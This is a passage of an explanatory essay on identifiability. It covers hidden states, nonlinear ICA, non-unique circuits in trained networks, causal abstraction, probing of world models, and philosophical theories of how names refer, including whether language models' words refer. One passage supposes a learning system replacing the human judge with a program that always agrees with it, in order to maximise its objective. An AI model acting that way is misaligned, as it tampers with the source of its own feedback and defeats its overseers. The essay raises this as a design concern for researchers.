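Another model has two moods that affect each other:

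$$p_{t+1}=q_t,\quad q_{t+1}=0.7q_t-0.1p_t,\quad y_t=p_t,\quad p_1=2,\ q_1=0.7.$$

Both models give exactly the observed scores. Setting $p=a+b$ and $q=0.5a+0.2b$ turns one model into the other, so no series of interruptions could favour either.

Every minimal model of this behaviour, whatever its coordinates, has two state variables and the decay factors 0.5 and 0.2, so these features are identifiable from the scores, but which mood affects which is not. A symmetry is a change to a model that leaves all its observable predictions the same, and the scores can identify the judge's moods at most up to such a change. If she also has a third mood that never influences her answers, it can't be detected from the scores.

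### Latent variables that a learner infers

Machine-learning researchers run into the same freedom when they train a model to explain data by latent variables. Suppose the observations come from two independent hidden sources, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Replace them with

$$s_1'=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad s_2'=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The new variables also have variance 1. Their covariance is $(1-1)/2=0$, and since they are jointly normal, they are independent. If we undo the rotation in the step that turns sources into observations, the distribution of the data doesn't change. So if the true sources are tiredness and temper, a learner has just as much reason to report their sum and difference as to report the sources themselves.

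Independent component analysis (ICA) is used to recover hidden sources by assuming that they are independent. If the observations are linear mixtures and at most one source is Gaussian, ICA can recover the sources up to their order, sign and scale. But if the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is not enough to identify the sources. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 how to construct independent components from any data. With two continuous variables, let $z_1$ be the percentile of $x_1$, and let $z_2$ be the percentile of $x_2$ among cases with the same $x_1$. Then $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent, whatever process produced $x_1$ and $x_2$. Starting with $x_2$ instead generally gives a different independent pair. Locatello and colleagues proved a related impossibility result in 2019 for "disentangled" representations, which are supposed to give each factor behind the data its own coordinate.

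One solution is to use information beyond the observations themselves. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018), Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner add an auxiliary variable, such as the time of each observation. They train a classifier to distinguish observations paired with their real times from observations paired with shuffled times, and prove that this can recover the sources. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to variational autoencoders, networks that compress data into latent variables and then reconstruct it.

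The rotated Gaussians show why varying the conditions helps. Suppose the variance of $s_1$ rises to 4 during night sittings while that of $s_2$ stays at 1. The covariance of the rotated variables is then $(4-1)/2=1.5$, so they are no longer independent at night and the learner can reject them. If both variances had risen to 4, the rotated variables would have stayed independent and the learner could not have rejected them. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), sufficiently varied conditions identify the sources up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. The learner can isolate a variable that rises and falls with tiredness, but it doesn't learn that the variable is tiredness or on what scale to measure it. These guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite data.

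Interventions on hidden variables can remove symmetries too. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed small networks of noisy units that compute parity (whether the number of active inputs is odd). In a five-unit network with two units hidden, recordings of the other three depend on the hidden units only through the product of their fidelities. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore give exactly the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, however long the recording lasts. Setting one hidden unit once is enough to distinguish the two pairs.

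Researchers in causal representation learning look for hidden variables and the causal relations between them at the same time. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a detailed model and a simpler one agree under all corresponding interventions, this doesn't determine where each simple variable is in the detailed model. To locate them, each simple variable needs its own block of detailed variables.

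### Circuits in trained networks

These problems also arise for a trained neural network, even though its engineers can read every weight. Nobody can follow millions of weights, so researchers look for a simpler algorithm that the network implements, and for the parts that implement it. A part that reproduces some behaviour by itself is called a circuit.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such explanations are unique, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed xor, which can be built from simpler gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The team ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for logic gates whose values fitted the activations of each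 neuron in these circuits, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

They also searched in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as the algorithms' variables did. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with a combined total of 159 mappings onto the neurons. As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

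The weights of these toy networks were known, but more than one simplified description fit them, partly because of how the descriptions were tested. In a very small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy an input $X$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output stays correct if we delete either node alone, so a researcher who wants the smallest circuit that reproduces the outputs must choose arbitrarily between $A$ and $B$, although the network uses both. Intervening on one node at a time shows that neither one-node circuit is enough. When $X$ is 0, forcing $A$ to 1 makes the output 1, which a circuit containing only $B$ can't reproduce, and the matching test on $B$ rules out the circuit containing only $A$. In larger networks, a redundant pathway may be active only in some contexts, and finding a sufficient set of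 interventions is an open problem.

The non-uniqueness persists in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally distinct but interchangeable circuits in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour almost exactly. A large network has so many subsets of connections that some add up to nearly the same result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices of method and finds that the evidence for particular circuits doesn't hold up, which is a problem for anyone who has to submit such evidence to a regulator.

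Still, some circuits look unique. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of particular groups of neurons in three families of pre-trained models, and finds that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer but less common when it is confident. He and colleagues studied a task in which a language model must work out who receives something in a sentence. They looked for the heads that carried the answer among the model's attention heads, which move information between words. In each of five models that differed only in their random seed, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed their test. In GPT-2 small, which has the same architecture, the smallest sufficient set had three heads. All six models were at least 98.9 per cent accurate, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

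### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Claims that a network implements an algorithm usually rest on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions on the two have matching effects. Researchers test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on two inputs, replace the part of the internal state thought to hold a variable in one run with the same part from the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm's would. The map is usually linear, so a variable can correspond to a direction in the space of activations instead of to particular neurons.

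Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction, under interchange interventions, of any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input and that some state of each layer can produce each output. Roughly, because every layer preserves the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can work out the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variable without relying on the network to compute it, and put the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map can translate back into activations that make the later layers give the required answer.

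Sutter and colleagues then trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the same kind of giving-and-receiving sentences. The maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on interchange interventions even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. So a perfect score from a map this flexible is no evidence that a network uses the algorithm.

But the maps failed when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training, and scores for linear maps followed the model's own progress on the task much more closely. Both results suggest that causal abstraction does constrain something once researchers limit the maps and test them on new cases. It is unclear how strict the limit should be. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but say they can't formally justify that choice. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear map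 can connect causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. A somewhat more flexible map could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of permitted maps as part of what it means for a system to implement a computation.

### Did the orbit model learn the force law?

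When researchers simulate planets, they know the law that generated the data. A network that fits ellipses and a network that calculates forces can predict the same positions for a planet orbiting a fixed star. Their predictions would differ if the star lost half its mass partway through an orbit.

Vafa and colleagues judged their orbit model by the inconsistent force laws it implied after further training. They reasoned that many functions fit a small dataset, so the one a network learns shows which kinds of function it tends to learn. For our solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces and examined how the network filled in the rest. They ran related tests on networks trained on moves in the board game Othello. These networks often reconstructed the board incorrectly but still got the legal next moves right. They seemed to merge boards that allow the same next moves. This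 is cruder than the merging in Moore's minimal machine, because two such boards can still lead to different games.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, replied that the further training had damaged what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but froze the network and fitted a single linear readout to its activations. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After further training like that of Vafa and colleagues, the correlation was 0.05. The star's mass was constant in the further training data, and afterwards the most altered neurons tracked the planet's speed and distance less well. Retraining can also overstate what a network had learned before the test. In a simulated supernova, readouts from frozen networks never got much above 0.2, but full retraining gave 0.71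 because the network had learned the answer during the test.

This reply weakens the original negative result, but a correlation of 0.91 doesn't show that the network uses force to predict orbits. Liu and colleagues could also read force from their ellipse-fitting network, with an R² of about 0.9, compared with at most 0.83 for a correlation of 0.91. In their simulations, the ellipse and the planet's position on it determine the force, so we should expect some trace of force. The R² for force rose to 0.999 only when the network could see just two time steps, and the R² for the ellipse's dimensions then fell from 0.998 to about 0.9. The ellipse-fitting network also made better long-range predictions, so selecting for accuracy would have favoured it.

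Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, likewise found that a better physical readout doesn't necessarily make long forecasts more reliable. It would be more convincing to change the force the network represents and see the predicted orbit bend accordingly.

### Do differences that no experiment reveals matter?

Some differences that no experiment can reveal don't seem to matter. If the two models of the judge's moods are two descriptions of the same brain state, asking which is correct is like asking whether a room is really 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. They allow that several explanations of a network could be acceptable if each helps people predict and control it.

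Often, though, "no experiment" means only that no experiment with the buttons and the lamp would work. He and colleagues constructed a network of four noisy units with loops, and a chain without loops, that have the same input-output law at a particular delay. They define an information distance $D^*$ for a claim as the average evidence per trial that the best available experiment gives against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. Establishing the claim with an error probability of at most $\alpha$ takes at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average. If experimenters can only set the input and read the output at that delay, $D^*$ is 0, and no number of trials will show that the network has loops. If they can also record from one internal unit, they get odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. An engineer who expects to open the box next year therefore has a good reason to care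 now about what is in it.

Damage and modification also break the equivalence. Suppose a drug acts directly on one of the judge's moods and holds it at 0. If that mood is alarm, her scores after an interruption are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If it is $q$, they are 2, 0 and 0. Once a drug can act on one variable separately, the choice of coordinates is no longer a convention. Similarly, a network with two copies of a pathway gives the same outputs as a network with one until someone cuts a connection in the pathway.

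Some people also care about the system itself. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a quantity, $\varphi$, that depends on how a system's parts affect each other. $\varphi$ is 0.28 bits for the network with loops and 0 for the chain. Critics use such pairs against the theory, since behaviour could never confirm that only one of the two is conscious. The theory may well be wrong, but anyone who thinks a system's inner organisation bears on whether it can suffer needs evidence from inside the system, and partial access may not be enough. He and colleagues show that when one unit of a four-unit network goes unrecorded, the same one-step recordings can fit values of $\varphi$ from 0 to 1.13 bits, out of a possible maximum of 1.21.

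## How names come to refer to particular things

Even a complete description of how the judge works would equally fit an identical judge at the next terminal. Yet people often refer to one particular person, usually by name. Philosophers of language disagree about how this works, and their two main accounts differ in much the same way as the fitting objective and the pointing objective.

### Reference by best fit

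On the description theory, which grew out of the work of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, speakers associate a description with a name, and the name refers to whatever satisfies the description. "Aristotle" might be short for "the last great philosopher of antiquity". Devitt (1998), in *Reference*, explains the theory's appeal with the planet Venus, which the Greeks called "Hesperus" when they saw it in the evening and "Phosphorus" when they saw it in the morning. Astronomers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus, whereas it is trivial that Hesperus is Hesperus. Since both names refer to Venus, they must differ in some other way, and on the description theory they differ in their associated descriptions, "the star that rises in the evening" and "the star that rises in the morning".

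Speakers associate different descriptions with the same name, and some of the descriptions are false. John Searle and Peter Strawson therefore proposed in the late 1950s that a name refers to whatever satisfies most of a cluster of descriptions. If the descriptions are $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_n$ and some count for more than others, the referent is roughly

$$\arg\max_y\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,[\varphi_i(y)],$$

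where $[\varphi_i(y)]$ is 1 if the description is true of $y$ and 0 otherwise. The fitting objective has the same form. Both score the candidates by how well they match some stored information and choose the best match, and neither takes account of where the information came from.

### Fit without reference

The story that did most to discredit the description theory comes from Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt actually did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Schmidt would then be the only person who fits the description. If the description theory is right, these people are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel", and their sentence "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" is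 true. Kripke judges that they are talking about Gödel and saying something false about him.

The story is fiction, but Kripke also gives real cases. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms for arithmetic. Richard Dedekind apparently discovered them first, but these people still mean Peano when they say "Peano". Others can say only that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something", which fits thousands of people, but they still mean Feynman when they use his name.

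A defender can change the description to "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". But if most people came to credit Dedekind with the Peano axioms, a speaker who hadn't heard would still mean Peano by "Peano", even though a description of this kind would pick out Dedekind. Searle suggested adding "the individual whom others in my community call 'Einstein'" to the cluster. Devitt objects that such descriptions risk circularity, since the others may be relying on the same description.

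All of this rests on judgements about what people mean, and not everyone shares them. Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, discusses a paper in which Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich argue that speakers in Hong Kong take "Gödel" in the story to refer to Schmidt. Devitt replied in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity* (2021) that critics have concentrated on the most fanciful example. The argument depends more on everyday cases of ignorance and error, and Devitt cites experiments on how people use names, including one of Devitt's own, that support Kripke's judgements about those cases.

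Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, describes a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except for the liquid in its rivers and lakes. This liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. Oscar, an English speaker in 1750, has an exact counterpart on Twin Earth with the same thoughts and feelings. No one on either planet can yet analyse the liquids. Both men call their local liquid "water", but Oscar is referring to H₂O and his counterpart to XYZ. Nothing in Oscar's head can explain the difference, because his counterpart's head contains the same things.

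According to Putnam, what a word like "water" refers to depends on a sample. A speaker who points to a glass and says "this is water" means whatever is the same liquid as what is in the glass, and finding out what that is can take decades of chemistry. She also assumes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what people around her call water. If the glass holds gin, she doesn't want the definition to stand, and some fallback condition applies instead.

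The Gödel and Schmidt example shows that the best fit for a description can be the wrong referent, and Twin Earth shows that a word can refer to just one of two things that fit equally well. Both points apply to the judge. If an engineer asks for "whoever would give these 1,000 answers", the lookup table fits better than the judge does. If a court on Twin Earth has an identical judge, file and learner, "whatever produced this file" refers to a different woman there, although nothing inside the two learners differs.

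### First uses and later ones

Around 1970 Kripke and Keith Donnellan offered the causal-historical account as an alternative. On this account, someone names a thing by perceiving it and saying "this is to be N" or by describing it. Others learn the name from the first users and pass it on. A speaker today refers to whatever was named at the start of that chain, even if everything she believes about it is false and she has forgotten who taught her the name.

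Kripke requires people learning a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has broken the chain. Devitt points out that Kripke requires this intention only at the moment of learning, although many readers, including Searle, thought he required it every time a speaker uses the name. Afterwards, the speaker simply has an ability to use the name, acquired in the right way.

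Labels on data work similarly. An engineer who has met the judge labels the judge's file "Judge 7" and passes it on. If a colleague likes the label and reuses it for a test script, an unbroken causal path still connects the first label to the second, but the second doesn't refer to the judge. A log of every copying operation might look the same whether the colleague meant to keep the original reference or start a new one.

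### Fixing a reference and giving a meaning

Kripke calls a term a rigid designator if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. Suppose Aristotle had died as a teenager, so that Plato was the last great philosopher of antiquity. "The last great philosopher of antiquity was fond of dogs" is true of that situation if Plato was fond of dogs, while "Aristotle was fond of dogs" is true of it if Aristotle was. The name is rigid and the description isn't, so they can't have the same meaning.

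A description can still fix what a name refers to. Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet from disturbances in the orbits of other planets. If he named it "Neptune" before anyone had seen it, he fixed the name's reference by describing what the planet did. He could then know without looking that if a planet caused the disturbances, Neptune did. But this wasn't a necessary truth. If Neptune had been knocked off course a million years earlier, it would have caused no such disturbances but would still have been Neptune. Kripke criticised Frege for using "sense" both for a term's meaning and for whatever determines its reference.

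"Whatever produced this file" resembles Le Verrier's description because it identifies an unseen cause by its effects. It matters a great deal whether the designers use it to fix a reference or to give a meaning. Suppose the file is still growing and the description is "whoever answers questions at this terminal". In the earlier example, answering yes was worth 0.7 to the system and calling the judge first was worth 0.9. Now suppose the system could replace the judge with a program that always agrees with it. If the description gives the meaning, the program's answers become the ones that count, so the system is certain to match them and the plan is worth 1. If the description only fixed the reference to the woman who was there at the start, replacing her doesn't change what she would say, and the plan is worth 0.7.

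In symbols, the rigid pointer has the value $V(x,J_w)$ and the non-rigid one has $V(x,J_{w,x})$, where $J_w$ is whoever typed the answers in world model $w$ and $J_{w,x}$ is whoever would be answering if the system did $x$. $J_w$ varies from one world model to another because the learner may not know who typed the answers, just as Le Verrier didn't know what Neptune looked like, but it doesn't vary with the system's own choices.

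Devitt notes that we can make an ordinary description rigid by adding "in the actual world", as in "the person who, in the actual world, taught Alexander the Great". This answers the argument about Aristotle and the dogs, but it doesn't help when a speaker's description is false. For the same reason, making a pointer rigid doesn't correct it if it picked out the wrong thing.

Suppose it emerges that a clerk secretly typed all 1,000 answers. "Whatever produced this file" then refers to the clerk, just as "the man who discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic" refers to Schmidt. If the designers instead met the judge and named her, the name still refers to her, though they can learn little about her from the file. A causal description is therefore different from a name with a causal history, and designers have to choose whether they mean the person they met or the author of the answers. Kripke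 considers whether a name might itself be ambiguous in this way, so that a logician who says Gödel used a diagonal argument at some step in the proof means whoever wrote the proof. He thinks not, because she would withdraw the remark if she learned about Schmidt. Designers could work out which person they mean by asking which of their own statements they would withdraw if they learned about the clerk.

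Some philosophers, including David Lewis and Frank Jackson, have proposed that all names work through causal descriptions. On their view, "Gödel" refers to Gödel because speakers associate it with "the entity that stands in relation R to my use of 'Gödel'", where R is whatever relation the causal theory supplies. Devitt objects that ordinary speakers don't know what R is, and that even causal theorists shouldn't claim to have discovered it. He also argues that if the name already stands in R to Gödel, that is enough to explain the reference, so the description is unnecessary.

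The objection that the description adds nothing is convincing for human speakers but less so for a machine. A file can stand in every relevant relation to the judge even if the learner's objective makes no use of that fact, and writing R into the objective is one way to change that. The worry about ignorance then becomes more serious, because the designers have to state a relation that nobody has stated exactly.

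Descriptions also depend on other words. If "tiger" refers by way of "striped" and "carnivorous", we must also explain what those words refer to, and Devitt argues that some words must eventually connect directly with the world. The best candidates are words like "this". In "whatever produced this file", a learner might learn "file" and "produced" from definitions, but "this" has to refer to a particular copy through the learner's contact with it.

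### What exactly the name attached to

When someone names a thing, she is in causal contact with many things at once, so that contact alone doesn't determine which one she has named. Devitt calls this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". A person naming Aristotle sees him, but she also sees a part of his body and a brief stage of his life. The problem is worse for words that name kinds. The first people to use "horse" were looking at animals that were horses, mammals and vertebrates, and perhaps also pets and investments. A causal chain back to those animals doesn't determine which of these kinds the word stands for.

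The judge's file has the same trouble. Her hand produced it, and so did her whole body, a tired woman on one particular afternoon, a person with a past and a future, and an officer of the court. (Nearer causes, such as the keyboard, are a separate problem.)

Devitt answers with a hybrid theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) explains it, borrowing a name is purely causal, but the person who first names a thing must think of it as roughly the right kind of thing. Someone who names a dog "Spot" must at least think of it as an animal. If he takes it for a spot in his field of vision, he hasn't named the dog.

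Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, tests this with a man who sees a flower pot outside a neighbour's house every day, mistakes it for a black cat, and gives the "cat" a name. On Devitt's theory the name refers to nothing, which seems right. But if he had mistaken a raccoon for a cat, he would seem to have named it successfully, and nobody has worked out how wrong he can be before the naming fails.

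So a causal pointer still needs some description, though much less than a description theory requires. Suppose the learner's world model contains 1,000 things that helped produce the file. Choosing one of them takes about 10 bits. Describing the judge well enough to distinguish her from everyone else by fit alone could take far more, and no description would distinguish her from her counterpart on Twin Earth. "The person whose keystrokes wrote this file" rules out the hand and the court, but leaves open whether the designers mean the judge as she was that afternoon or as she would be after a night's sleep. "Person" must also already correspond to something in the learner's world model, and why it does is another question about reference.

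The kind term also lets the pointer fail safely. If a script wrote the file, "the person who wrote it" refers to nobody, and designers can supply a fallback like the one Putnam describes for the glass of gin. For example, the system could ask for instructions if the chain doesn't lead to a person. With "whatever wrote it", the pointer would refer to the script, and the system's objective would require it to serve the script.

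### When the reference moves

Gareth Evans objected in 1973 that a name can come to refer to something new even when every speaker means to preserve its reference. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson, 2022) retells his main example in slightly simplified form. Until the thirteenth century, "Madagascar" named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard the name from sailors and intended to use it as they did, but somehow came to believe that the place was an island. European mapmakers followed his book and drew a large island off the east coast. In about 1500, winds drove the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias to an island near where his map showed one, and we can suppose he called it Madagascar. Everyone in the chain meant to preserve the reference, so the simple causal account implies that people who say "Madagascar" today are talking about part of the mainland.

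Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information speakers associate with it. The source need not fit that information, because the information can be false. Today most of what people believe about Madagascar comes from the island, so the name refers to the island. In another of Evans's examples, mathematicians find an urn containing remarkable proofs with the name "Ibn Khan" written below them. They use the name for the author, unaware that it belonged to a scribe who copied the proofs much later. The name traces back to the scribe, but on Evans's account it refers to the author because the information comes from him.

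The dominant source of information associated with a name can also be the wrong referent. Yang imagines a reclusive young writer who invents the life of a famous author and calls him J. D. Salinger, without knowing that a real author has that name. A publisher sells the manuscript as Salinger's biography, and most of what the public believes about Salinger soon comes from it. On Evans's theory, "Salinger" would seem to refer to the young writer, but surely people would have false beliefs about the real author instead.

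Devitt keeps the idea that naming events fix a name's reference, but he allows a name to have many of them. Whenever someone uses a name while perceiving a thing, that use grounds the name in the thing again, and the reference changes once the overall pattern of groundings has changed. The false biography doesn't change the reference of "Salinger", because its readers never perceive the young writer while using the name. "Madagascar" came to refer to the island as more and more people used the name while looking at it.

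Michaelson complains that this amounts to a voting scheme, much like the weighted cluster of descriptions that the causal theory was supposed to replace. The theory doesn't specify how much each use of a name should count. Suppose people had used "Madagascar" 300 times while looking at the mainland. If all uses count equally, the name starts to refer to the island with the 301st use there. If the old uses count a tenth as much, it does so with the 31st.

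On Michaelson's alternative, "Futurism", later events can help determine what an earlier use of a name referred to. Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on *Heebie Jeebies* counts as the first scat recording partly because of what other musicians did afterwards. Similarly, Dias's use of "Madagascar" started a new practice because other people later used the name to coordinate their thoughts and actions about the island. If his use hadn't caught on, it would have been just a mistake. Michaelson leaves open when the old practice ended.

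In the judge's file, 960 answers come from her and 40 from the clerk, so she is the dominant source. If the clerk types every answer from then on, he overtakes her after another 921. Designers who meant the woman herself would regard his answers as contamination, while designers who meant whoever does the court's work would accept the change. The history is the same in both cases, so the designers have to choose which they mean. They also have a reason to avoid a Futurist pointer, because a system with enough influence over later events could help determine what its designers had been referring to.

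### Whether language models' words refer

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) argues that a word can refer to someone because its history leads back to that person. Its example is an imaginary student, Luke, whose entire knowledge of Peano is a sentence he has just read saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete in 1931. When Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his one substantive belief fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same words in the sand, they would say nothing about anyone, because their marks have no such history. The words in a language model's training text do have such histories, and these could be enough for the model's own words to refer, even if it can't trace them. This is a reply to people who conclude that a model's words can't refer because it learns only from text and has never seen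 Peano or anything else.

For Mandelkern and Linzen, whether a model's words refer mainly depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way. Models use language in ordinary ways when they interact, which is some evidence that they do. But a speaker may also need an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have one. They warn against demanding more of models than of children, who refer successfully without being able to explain what reference is. They also imagine someone isolated from birth whose only contact with the world is a text screen. If he learned to converse through it, most people would probably accept that his words referred.

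Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), replies that a word's history doesn't generally ground its reference. H₂O figures in the history of our word "water" and XYZ doesn't, so the history explains why the word refers to H₂O instead of XYZ. But whenever H₂O has been present at a use of the word, so has oxygen, so the history can't explain why the word refers to H₂O instead of oxygen. One might answer that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who apply the word in scientific work only to pure samples of H₂O. But even chemists vary in what they count as water, depending on how much the mix of isotopes matters to an experiment, and we would still need to explain how other speakers defer to only the right uses.

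This is the qua problem again, with oxygen in place of the judge's hand. It is a good objection to the view that history is sufficient, but it applies as much to people's words as to models'. Besides this history, people may have intentions, which were part of Kripke's account from the beginning. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models had such intentions, or if reference didn't require deference, but doubts that either condition holds. Since Mandelkern and Linzen had already left the question of intentions open, the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

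*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* attributes the intentions that let ChatGPT's names refer to its designers. It rejects Steffen Koch's argument that models inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text, as speakers do when they borrow names from each other. Training uses the text as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count the word "and" in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. The essay relies partly on ChatGPT's description of itself, which is weak evidence, but the point about training doesn't depend on it. The essay's own argument starts with a bank's automatic message to "Samuel". Nobody at the bank has Samuel in mind, but he filled in a form, and the bank built a system that would use his name to refer to him. Similarly, a thermostat's display can be true because its makers designed it to show the temperature.

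The bank's arrangement would work for the judge. It combines a record that connects a label to one person with a general intention that the label follow the record. An intention that a model should produce true sentences is much less specific and doesn't determine whom "Peano" refers to. The essay fills this gap by suggesting that a model treats names roughly as Searle thought people do, as clusters of descriptions. But then a model that had learned about Peano only from Luke's sentence would be referring to Gödel.

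Mandelkern and Linzen also set aside whether a model itself, rather than its words, refers to things. Someone who wants a system to act on behalf of a particular person would need more than for its words to refer to that person. Luke's word refers to Peano, but if he wanted to lay flowers on Peano's grave and relied on the one thing he believes about him, he would take them to Gödel's grave.

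## Arguments that nothing fixes reference uniquely

On the causal account, Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because of how the word reached Luke. Putnam's Twin Earth story had helped make that account popular. But in a lecture in December 1976, Putnam argued that causes can't single out what our words refer to either, at least on the usual picture of a world that exists independently of our theories. His argument relies on the fact that we can change what every word in a language refers to without changing which sentences are true.

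### Shuffling what the words refer to

We can imagine a world that contains only the judge, the clerk and a keyboard, and a language with three names and two other expressions. The judge presses the keyboard, and nothing else presses anything. We then exchange the three things so that the clerk takes the judge's place, the keyboard takes the clerk's, and the judge takes the keyboard's.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
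|---|---|---|
| "Judge" | the judge | the clerk |
| "Clerk" | the clerk | the keyboard |
| "Keyboard" | the keyboard | the judge |
| "is a person" | the judge, the clerk | the clerk, the keyboard |
| "presses" | the judge to the keyboard | the clerk to the judge |

"Judge presses Keyboard" is true on the usual interpretation. It is also true on the shuffled one, where "Judge" refers to the clerk, "Keyboard" refers to the judge, and "presses" stands for a relation that holds from the clerk to the judge. "Keyboard is a person" is false on the usual interpretation, and it is false on the shuffled one because the judge isn't one of the two things to which "is a person" applies there.

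To see that this works in general, let $I$ be the usual interpretation and $\pi$ any shuffle of the things in the world. Define a new interpretation by

$$I_\pi(c)=\pi(I(c)),\qquad I_\pi(R)=\{(\pi(a_1),\dots,\pi(a_n)):(a_1,\dots,a_n)\in I(R)\}$$

for each name $c$ and each predicate $R$. The things that a sentence names stand in the relation $I(R)$ exactly when their replacements stand in $I_\pi(R)$. "Not", "and" and "or" only combine sentences of this kind, and "every" and "some" range over the same things in a different order. So every sentence keeps its truth value, including sentences that nobody has written yet. Three things allow six interpretations of this sort, and twenty things allow about $2.4\times10^{18}$.

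Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, imagines laying out every object in the world with its labels, then moving the objects but not the labels. More data of the same kind can't reveal the move, because any added true sentences are also true on both interpretations. The two judges whom a learner knew only as 1 and 2 are a small example.

Sentences about what would have happened don't obviously help fix reference. Putnam defined "cats\*" and "mats\*" so that the cats\* are actually cherries and the mats\* are actually trees, yet "A cat is on a mat" and "A cat\* is on a mat\*" have the same truth value in every possible situation. Button discusses Vann McGee's objection that some names must be rigid designators, which rules out shuffles that vary arbitrarily between situations. Using the same shuffle in every situation is also difficult, because different things exist in different situations.

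### Putnam's argument, step by step

The lecture *Realism and Reason* (Putnam, 1977) argues against what Putnam called metaphysical realism. Metaphysical realists hold that the world is independent of how we represent it, that true sentences correspond to it, and that even a theory with every virtue we can test for might be false. The argument uses the logician's notion of a *model* of a theory, which is a collection of objects together with an interpretation on which every sentence of the theory is true of them.

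1. Let $T$ be an ideal theory. It is complete and consistent, it predicts every observation correctly, and it is as simple and elegant as anyone could wish. We leave open only whether it is true.
2. The world has infinitely many pieces, and it follows from $T$ that there are infinitely many things.
3. By the completeness theorem of logic, $T$ has models of every infinite size, so one of them has exactly as many members as the world has pieces.
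4. Pair the members of this model with the pieces of the world, one to one, and carry the interpretation across. $T$ is now true of the world.
5. The resulting interpretation meets every constraint on reference. It agrees with all our observations, because $T$ does, and it makes the ideal theory true.
6. So nothing makes it the wrong interpretation, and it makes no sense to suppose that $T$ might be false.

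The mathematics matters less than it seems to. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, as long as the theory is consistent and the world has enough things in it. The proof never assumes that $T$ is ideal, so if the argument works, it also seems to show that a careless but consistent theory can't be false, which is even harder to believe.

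The fifth step is the disputed one. In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen (1997) imagines a theory on which infinitely many things are water and infinitely many aren't. If the world contains only finitely many water molecules, and every sample of water is a collection of them, then the theory is false under any interpretation where "water" refers to water. Putnam's construction still produces an interpretation that makes the theory true, but only by giving "water" another referent. So the argument succeeds only if nothing already fixes water as the referent of "water".

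### "Just more theory"

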